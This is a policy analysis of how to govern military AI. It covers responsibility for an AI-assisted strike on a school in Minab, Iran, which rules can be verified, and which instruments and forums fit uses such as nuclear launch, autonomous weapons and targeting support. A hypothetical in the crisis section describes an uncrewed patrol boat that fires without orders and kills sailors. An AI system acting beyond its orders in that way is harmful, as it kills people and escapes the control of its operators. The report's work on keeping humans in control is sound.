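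The Pentagon has acted faster before. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military released a long, partly redacted report less than seven months later.

### Who answers for a strike

A state is responsible under international law for the conduct of its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders. If they break the law, the state must stop the violation and make reparation. Using AI does not change this, because the people who operate the software are part of those forces. State responsibility also covers failures that no individual caused alone. If one American office knew about the school and another attacked it, the United States cannot use its unconnected databases as an excuse.

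Still, a civilian death alone does not prove a violation. Attackers must take feasible steps to verify a target, and an honest mistake after proper checks is lawful. The school in Minab had a playground and a website, and an analyst had already noticed the change. On the facts reported so far, the case that the United States failed to take feasible precautions looks strong, regardless of what any individual officer knew.

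Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council went further in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the non-binding report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the experts could have said more to make their case convincing. One difficulty is that aiming a missile at a building that planners mistook for a naval facility is easier to classify as a failure of precautions than as an indiscriminate attack, unless the planners ignored a warning.

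Enforcement is weak in either case. Iran has no obvious way to bring a claim before an international court without American consent. A payment without an admission of responsibility is more likely. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Eight years later the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

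Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they had effective control over their forces, knew or should have known that those forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not do what they reasonably could to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, which a program cannot commit, and the staff who approved the strike on the school in Minab apparently did not know it was a school. After the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them because it judged the attack unintentional. The International Criminal Court could prosecute individuals over Minab only if Iran, which is not a member, accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, which the United States could veto.

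Some philosophers and lawyers think autonomous weapons make it harder to assign responsibility. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a machine makes a choice its users could not predict, it is unfair to blame the commander, who did not make the choice, or the programmer, who may have warned that such errors were possible. He also argued that punishing the machine would be meaningless. On this view, the resulting accountability gap is a reason not to use such weapons.

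The usual reply is that a person always decides to use the weapon. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon over a city can be held responsible for that decision, just as a driver can be held responsible for setting off with faulty brakes. Gubrud and Altmann would write this into a treaty. Commanders without enough information to judge an attack would have to hold fire, and they could not use the system's technical limits as an excuse.

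This works well for reckless use, but it could make an officer a scapegoat. The commander in Minab may have relied on a database entry that looked the same as thousands of correct ones. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid reliance on any machine "preprocessing of raw data", which is hardly practical when software processes every satellite image. There therefore seems to be a real gap in criminal responsibility, though a narrower one than Sparrow suggests. The gap existed before AI, as the Kunduz and *Vincennes* cases show. States can still be held responsible in such cases, but there is a lack of courts to hear the claims.

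In Minab, AI mostly added confusion about who was supposed to check how old the intelligence was. Staff reportedly expected Maven to notice that it was out of date, and Palantir says this was never its job. Lawfare argues that the US military already has what it needs to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that protect civilians, and so do not get them. A contract could say whether the supplier or the buyer must flag old data, and an order could name the officer who confirms the date of the latest image.

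Such a check would not need many people. If it took 20 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or 42 people working one eight-hour shift. That is a small staff for a force able to hit 1,000 targets in a day, although they would have to be in place beforehand and the commander would have to be willing to wait for them.

### What could be verified now

The table applies these methods to rules that governments have proposed or could adopt soon. The judgements assume that states allow no new inspections.

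| Rule | What outsiders could check today | Verifiable now? |
|---|---|---|
| No software that chooses its own targets | Little, apart from captured drones | No |
| Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | No |
| A working control link on weapons that search over land | Wreckage and captured weapons | Partly |
| Limits on area and endurance | Radar tracks, satellite images, wreckage | Largely |
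| Autonomous attacks only on objects such as tanks and radars | The pattern of what the weapons hit | Partly |
| Legal reviews and testing | Whether a procedure exists, but not how well it works | Partly |
| Engagement logs | Nothing, unless the state hands them over | No |
| Publishing an investigation by a deadline | Whether a report has appeared | Yes |

Limits on area and endurance are the closest to traditional arms control because an army that suspects a violation can check for itself. Engagement logs could become easier to verify if states agreed to share hashes in advance, which would reveal little secret information. For the foreseeable future, states will have to trust each other to follow any rule that depends on what a program can do.

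The deadline for publishing an investigation is the easiest rule on the list to check and needs no inspectors. It cannot guarantee an honest report, but anyone can see when a state has violated it by not publishing. If the United States had promised to publish within 180 days, it would have broken that promise on 27 August in the case of Minab.

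## Matching the type of rule to the military use

Governments that want to combine binding and non-binding rules for military AI have to consider more than how easily a rule can be verified when they decide which uses need a treaty and which need only a declaration, an order or a contract clause. A deadline for publishing an investigation is the easiest rule to check, but the most important is probably the one that keeps people in charge of nuclear launches, and outsiders can check almost nothing about it.

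### What experts have proposed

Rosen (2024), in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust*, argues that people wrongly treat military AI as a single category, as they would ballistic missiles. A law or policy that suits one use may be useless for another, so she wants governments to write rules for particular uses or groups of similar ones.

Experts agree most about nuclear weapons. In *Responsible by Design* (2025), GC REAIM, a commission that the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit, wants states to agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to use nuclear weapons stays under human control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban AI from making launch decisions, even under human oversight, and ban or tightly restrict AI that advises on nuclear strategy. In the law journal article *Taming the Terminator* (2025), Chang regards a ban on autonomous control of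 nuclear weapons as a practical first step.

The commission adds that states could make this commitment through national policy declarations, which usually have no legal force, so its position is less firm than it sounds. A declaration can bind the state that makes it only if the state intends it to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The commission also lists Russia among the nuclear powers that have already committed themselves, but the two documents it cites cover only the other four.

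The proposals diverge on military uses of AI beyond nuclear weapons. Chang expects no comprehensive treaty soon and suggests a few narrow bans, non-binding standards for testing, and national laws. He cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as a precedent for a narrow ban, which is an awkward choice because the convention has no inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

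GC REAIM wants a second binding agreement, on preventing incidents with military AI, modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. For everything else, it offers states a choice between a framework convention and a non-binding framework in which armed forces would assess themselves and review one another. Its five core recommendations do not include a treaty on autonomous weapons. This may be because its members include both Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the Pentagon's policy on these weapons in 2023, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned to ban them.

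Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a standing forum to a fixed treaty for test standards, because the standards must change as AI models do. But they would categorically ban "AI generals", their term for AI systems that give orders to human soldiers.

In a policy note for the commission, Persi Paoli and Afina focus on documents that armed forces already use. Rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may use force, could require a person to confirm every target that software suggests. A separate rule, which only a more senior commander could activate, could let a warship's defences fire without confirmation during a mass attack. Armies could also retest old AI systems before selling them to poorer countries, where conditions may differ from those the systems were trained for. Persi Paoli and Afina present these tools as a complement to treaties.

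The proposals also differ in whom and what they cover. Rosen points out that the American-led Political Declaration applies only to military organisations, so an intelligence agency such as the CIA could use AI to pick targets without being covered by it. A rule that applied to a particular use of AI, regardless of who the user is, would close this gap.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would give extra scrutiny to any system that needs modern AI to function, and so carries its risks, if that AI contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. These criteria would cover Maven, which the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out. They would exclude Israel's Harpy, a 1980s drone that homes in on radars with simple tracking software.

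In a companion note, Afina and Persi Paoli leave open the question of what governance is needed at which level. Four tests can help answer it.

### Four tests

**Severity of harm** is how bad the worst plausible result would be if the system fails or someone misuses it. It depends partly on whether the damage can be undone and whether it could lead to war between nuclear powers. Severe harm justifies the years of diplomacy that a treaty takes.

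**Military value forgone** is the advantage a military gives up by obeying the rule. It largely determines whether the states whose participation matters will accept and follow it.

The choice between a binding and a non-binding rule depends on both the military value of the use and how easily others can check compliance. A state has reason to keep a non-binding rule only while *qR* is greater than *G*, where *q* is the chance that others notice a breach, *R* is the harm to the state's reputation if they do, and *G* is its gain from the breach. A binding rule adds *L*, the further harm from breaking the law, such as countermeasures by other states or legal challenges in its own courts, so the state has reason to keep it while *q*(*R* + *L*) is greater than *G*.

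As an invented example, suppose *R* and *L* are both 20. If others notice half of all breaches, the non-binding rule holds until the gain from breaking it exceeds 10, and the binding rule until it exceeds 20. If they notice only one breach in 20, those limits fall to 1 and 2. Legal form therefore makes the most difference when others can see breaches and the forbidden weapon is useful but not decisive. When nobody can see a breach, either kind of rule lasts only if states have little wish to break it.

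The speed of technical change determines where in an agreement a rule belongs. Suppose that 15 per cent of the systems a definition covers become obsolete each year and their replacements fall outside it. After eight years without an amendment, the definition would cover only 0.85^8, or about 27 per cent, of the systems it should. If officials revised it every year, coverage would never fall below 85 per cent. Rules on fast-changing matters should go into an annex or a standard, and the treaty itself should contain only what will still make sense in 20 years.

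### Six uses, six kinds of rule

The two tables below apply these tests to six uses of military AI. The ratings and the allocation of rule types are this report's own proposal. No government or commission has endorsed them, and others could reasonably rate some uses differently.

| Use | Worst plausible harm | Military value forgone | Ease of checking | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI decide on a nuclear launch | Catastrophic | Low for most states | Almost impossible | Slow |
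| Autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate | High | Low | Partly possible, after a strike | Fast |
| Other autonomous weapons | High | High | Possible for area, endurance and targets | Very fast |
| Targeting decision support | High | High | Hard, except through investigations | Very fast |
| AI-run cyber operations against nuclear command | Catastrophic | Moderate, mainly for spying | Partly possible for the victim | Fast |
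| Logistics | Usually low | High | Hard, and seldom necessary | Fast |

| Use | Instrument | Forum | Checking method | Event that should harden the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Matching public declarations, then a short treaty | The five nuclear powers in the NPT, then the others | Published orders; talks between officers on procedures | Russia makes the same pledge as the other four |
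| Unpredictable autonomous weapons | Ban in a binding protocol | CCW until 2028 | Wreckage, test records, investigations | States agree on a test of predictability |
| Other autonomous weapons | Declared limits on area, endurance and targets, then a protocol | CCW; ceasefire talks for particular fronts | Radar tracks, satellite images, patterns of strikes | A ceasefire in Ukraine |
| Targeting decision support | Military orders, rules of engagement and contracts, based on a shared declaration | Defence ministries, alliances and the General Assembly's dialogue | Auditors; investigations published on time | An official finding that unchecked AI advice led to an unlawful strike |
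| Cyber operations against nuclear command | Written understanding that only people may order them, then a binding incidents agreement | US–China AI dialogue, then Russia | The victim's network records, compared with incident notices | A year of exercises in which both sides answer on time |
| Logistics | Purchasing rules and technical standards | Defence ministries | Internal audits | The software begins to feed a target list |

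Even a nuclear treaty that nobody could verify would make quiet withdrawal harder. When President Trump rescinded guidance on AI and nuclear decisions in June 2026, no other government had a right to advance notice. With the usual withdrawal clause, a government that wanted to automate launches would have to violate the treaty secretly or give its rivals months of notice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would have the rule cover advice as well as decisions. That would be safer, but Britain, France and the United States have objected to a UN text that covered whole command systems, and insisting on the broader rule could prevent agreement on the narrower one. Officers could discuss warning and advice in the meantime.

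A ban on unpredictable weapons needs a test that a commander can apply. The rule could require anyone launching an autonomous weapon to state in advance the area it will search, the longest time it will search and the kinds of object it may attack. The army would also need test results from similar conditions, so it would be illegal to use a drone in a snowbound town if it had passed tests only in open country. The army could keep the results secret and show them to investigators only after a suspicious strike. Commanders would lose little, because they also have reason to distrust a weapon that has not been tested in the conditions they face.

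The rule for other autonomous weapons is the hardest to get states to accept. An army under heavy jamming will not give up drones that work without a radio link while its enemy keeps them. A ceasefire would reduce the disadvantage of giving them up. The parties could write a zone without armed drones into the ceasefire agreement, which would bind them, and each could watch the zone on radar. The ban on weapons that target people, which the ICRC (2026) proposed in August, should have its own protocol so that states can reject it without rejecting limits on area and time.

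An international ban on AI for targeting decision support would be difficult because the technology has high military value and compliance is hard to verify. National orders and contracts can be much more specific, such as by stating who checks the age of an image. If the Pentagon ever publishes the investigation of the Minab school strike, it could lead the United States to turn such orders into a statute.

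A rule on AI cyber operations is easier to check than rules on most software, because a state may itself detect an AI agent that enters its nuclear network. A year of successful exercises would be a better reason to make this rule binding than a real intrusion would be, because exercises would give both militaries evidence that the procedure works, while an intrusion might leave leaders too angry to negotiate.

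Logistics software needs no international rule while it is used only to manage supplies such as fuel and spare parts. But a program that predicts when a friendly truck will need fuel can also predict where an enemy truck will stop for it. Once its output helps choose targets, the rules for targeting should apply, even if the contract still calls it logistics software.

### A framework treaty and its protocols

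One way to connect these rules is a framework treaty, which sets general duties and leaves the details to protocols that states join separately. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set almost no specific limits. Two years later the Montreal Protocol limited named chemicals, and its parties can tighten those limits by vote without ratifying the change. The protocol worked partly because manufacturers soon had substitutes for the chemicals. Armies have no good substitute yet for drones that resist jamming, so a framework treaty on military AI might not work as well.

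The CCW is already a framework of this kind, but it covers only weapons. Software such as Maven, or a chatbot that writes intelligence reports, would probably need a new framework convention, an idea that GC REAIM raises without drafting one. A short list of duties would be enough:

- name an office that answers for military AI and for incident notices
- review software that recommends targets as if it were a weapon
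- investigate serious incidents and publish the findings within 180 days, with secrets removed
- retest AI systems before transferring them to another country.

None of these duties would require an army to give up a weapon. They should still be binding, because outsiders can easily see whether a government has named an office or missed a deadline. A government could use a framework as an excuse, signing the general duties but accepting none of the protocols. The CCW guards against this by requiring each party to accept at least two protocols. A new convention could make the ban on unpredictable weapons compulsory for all its parties.

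Annexes would hold the parts that go out of date, such as the test of predictability, the list of objects that autonomous weapons may attack, and the format of test records. The 1974 treaty on safety at sea shows how to update them. Most of its technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own half of the world's merchant shipping. A state that objects can stay under the old text. A weapons treaty should also require objecting states to give their reasons in public. Opt-outs would leave some states under different rules, but few states would join a treaty that let a majority rewrite their armed forces' targeting rules without their consent.

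The voluntary consortium that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose could draft these annexes. They want the consortium instead of a treaty, but the two can work together, because states outside the treaty could still help write and adopt the test standards. This would give American engineers a role even while their government opposes binding rules.

Reporting should be modest at first. GC REAIM suggests an international database of military AI capabilities, covering known risks and, for weapons, internal components "such as code and algorithmic function". Few armies would publish that, so a first report could instead combine yearly figures on legal reviews with a list of the incidents under investigation. The commission's idea of a shared incident repository would also work better if states could describe a failure without naming the system or the place.

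Exit clauses should make withdrawal slow but possible. Withdrawal from the CCW takes effect after a year, and a state at war at that point stays bound until the fighting ends. A new protocol limiting area or endurance could also let a state suspend a limit towards an enemy that has broken it, after giving public notice and evidence. A limited, visible suspension would do less damage than Ukraine's decision to set aside the whole landmine convention. But the ban on unpredictable weapons should have no suspension clause. Those weapons endanger civilians on both sides, and general treaty law does not let states suspend humanitarian protections because an enemy has violated them.

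### Choosing a forum

The CCW includes the main military powers and has a mandate on autonomous weapons that runs until 2028. Its consensus rule gives every state a voice, but Afina and Persi Paoli note that this does not necessarily produce technical depth, and that some delegations consist only of diplomats in Geneva who also handle several other subjects. The CCW is also easy to obstruct. Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions before the November 2026 compromise, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026).

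The General Assembly can adopt a treaty text even if a few states object. A group of willing states can move fastest but is least likely to include the states that make the weapons.

A CCW protocol has another advantage that the debate about forums tends to overlook. Under the convention's rules, when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the parties that have accepted it stay bound only towards each other and towards a non-party that accepts and applies its rules. The landmine convention, by contrast, forbids mines "under any circumstances". A country next to Russia could therefore join a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons without being bound by its limits in a war with Russia, if Russia had neither accepted nor applied them. It would still have to obey general humanitarian law. Treaty supporters may dislike a rule that does not apply against the worst offenders, and they would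 be right to demand that the ban on unpredictable weapons be unconditional. But front-line states may accept limits on useful weapons only if those limits are reciprocal.

Some observers and former military officials say states should be ready to consider a process outside the consensus framework, InfoCom reports. Preparing for one could discourage opponents from blocking a CCW protocol, even if the outside process never begins. Suppose a treaty's opponent values having no new rules at 5, a weak CCW protocol at 3, and a stricter treaty that it does not join but that stigmatises its weapons at 2. Let *p* be the chance that supporters will go elsewhere if the CCW fails. The expected value of blocking is then 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 5 − 3*p*, which is less than 3 only if *p* is above two-thirds. Supporters therefore have to make their alternative look likely, for example by circulating a full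 draft in 2027 and naming a host country. But if the opponent cares so little about stigma that it values the outside treaty at 4, it will block however likely that treaty is. Russia may well be in that position, while the United States, with allies who want a treaty, may have more to lose from being outside one.

The best course for autonomous weapons is probably to work in the CCW until the mandate ends while preparing for the General Assembly. Supporters who left now would lose the text that the experts have agreed on. Supporters without a plan for 2028 would give opponents another reason to wait. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, has complained that technology is moving faster than diplomacy, Khaama Press reports.

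The other uses do not need a CCW decision. Nuclear launch concerns nine countries, and the rule on cyber operations can begin with two. Putting either before the CCW's 128 governments would be a mistake, because one objection could block an agreement that the nuclear powers would accept.

### When a major power stays out

Russia, the United States and Israel did most to block a binding mandate in November, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). At least one of them would probably refuse any protocol.

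If Russia alone stayed out, the limits on ordinary autonomous weapons would not apply in the war where armies use such weapons most, and this part of the design would fail there until a ceasefire. Reciprocity would spare Ukraine from having to restrain itself alone, but it would not protect people living near the front.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would work better, because Ukraine gains little from weapons it cannot predict and could follow the ban unilaterally. The ban would also give Ukrainian courts a more definite rule for judging captured operators. The arrangements for nuclear launch and incident notices, and national rules on targeting, would stay in place because none of them depends on the protocol. Keeping them separate is the main safeguard, and NATO members did not maintain such a separation with the revised CFE Treaty.

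If the United States did not join a protocol on autonomous weapons, allies that did would still fight alongside American forces. The convention that bans cluster munitions, which the United States has not joined, allows its parties to take part in joint operations with countries that still use them. The protocol would need a similar clause, or most of NATO would hesitate to sign. The clause would leave a loophole, because an allied officer might help plan an operation in which American drones made attacks that the protocol barred the officer's own drones from making. The protocol could reduce this loophole by forbidding parties to request such attacks.

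### When technology outruns a definition

Swarms could soon make the Geneva definition hard to apply by splitting its three functions among several drones. One drone might identify a vehicle, a second select it from a list, and a third engage it. The swarm as a whole would meet the definition, but no single drone would. A government that wanted to avoid the rule could therefore insist on judging each drone separately.

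The annex could settle this by listing examples, including swarms, and the parties could add new ones each year. Limits that depend less on the definition are a better protection. An agreement that no armed drone may enter a zone, or that none may search for longer than 20 minutes, would apply whatever software the drone runs, but it would also restrict remotely piloted drones.

Some future uses will not be weapons. An AI system that gives orders to an infantry company, such as the "AI generals" that Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to ban, fits none of the six uses well, but the four tests still apply. The possible harm is serious, nobody knows the military value yet, outsiders could check almost nothing, and the technology is changing very fast. These ratings favour national orders that require a human officer to issue every command, and a treaty ban only if states come to agree that they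 do not want such systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see little demonstrated benefit in the systems, which is a reason to seek the ban soon, before armies rely on them.

### When an accident happens in a crisis

Suppose two navies are facing each other near a disputed reef. An uncrewed patrol boat mistakes a coastguard ship's warning shots for an attack, fires back and kills six sailors. In the first minutes, the boat's owner uses the incident channel to report that nobody ordered the boat to fire, give the locations of its other uncrewed boats, and announce that it is recalling them. The other side can watch the boats turn around, which makes the rest of the message easier to believe. Over the following days, both navies preserve their records. Within 180 days, the owner publishes its findings.

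Each step depends on a rule already in place. If the boats have no working radio link, nobody can recall them. If the duty officer cannot acknowledge a notice without a minister's permission, the message may sit unanswered while commanders prepare to retaliate. The publication deadline could also lead a government to deny responsibility early and then feel that it had to defend the denial.

An accident could also destroy the agreement if the other side mistakes it for cheating and ends its own restraint for good. With a 5 per cent chance of such a misunderstanding each quarter, the agreement would last five years on average. If prompt notices cleared up four out of five of these misunderstandings, the chance would fall to 1 per cent and the average life would rise to 25 years.

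The framework could therefore state that an accident does not count as a violation if the owner reports it within a day and withdraws all systems of that type until it has found the cause. A government might abuse this by calling a deliberate attack an accident, but it would then lose the use of those systems in the middle of a confrontation. That loss should deter most abuse, though not a surprise attack by a state that has already decided on war.

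### Do soft layers delay a treaty?

After the November conference, Nicole van Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, warned that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to Anews. The campaign also complains that states have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without a clear path to a treaty, LB.ua reports.

The design has no declaration on unpredictable weapons because a declaration could displace a stronger protocol. The declared limits on other autonomous weapons should expire in 2028 unless states publicly renew them, so that the limits do not become permanent by default.

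Naming events that should make a rule binding is a weaker safeguard, because a non-binding text cannot force anyone to negotiate when the event occurs. A government could agree in 2026 that an unlawful strike would call for a statute, then argue that a particular strike did not count. Naming the event in advance at least gives legislators, journalists and allies a specific promise to cite. The main limit on delay is the willingness of treaty supporters to move to another forum when the mandate ends.

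For targeting decision support there are no treaty talks to delay, and a ministry can order better checks this week.

### Do binding layers restrain only the law-abiding?

Rosen gives a technical basis for this second objection: many weapons switch between modes with and without AI, which makes cheating much easier than under conventional arms control. She also reports an argument by Kenneth Payne, a GC REAIM commissioner, that if AI gives an adversary a decisive advantage, the responsible choice may be not to regulate beyond what the law already requires.

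Payne's argument is right about some weapons. A ban on all drones that choose their own targets would have left Ukraine weaker and Russia unaffected. The tests therefore give military value a lot of weight, and the limits on useful weapons depend on reciprocity.

The objection that a binding ban puts the armies that obey it at a disadvantage is much less convincing for weapons that armies do not need. After Syria killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin in 2013, Western armies did not rebuild their own stocks, because they had better ways to fight. Similarly, an army that gives up drones whose behavior it cannot predict loses a weapon that might hit its own troops, and its enemy gains little by keeping such drones.

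Binding rules are also useful whether or not the enemy follows them. A statute protects an officer who refuses to approve targets at a rate of one every few seconds. It gives a supplier legal as well as ethical grounds to refuse when a ministry asks it to remove a safeguard. Anthropic had no such statute to rely on in its dispute with the Pentagon. Rules on checking targets can help a law-abiding army avoid hitting a school by mistake.
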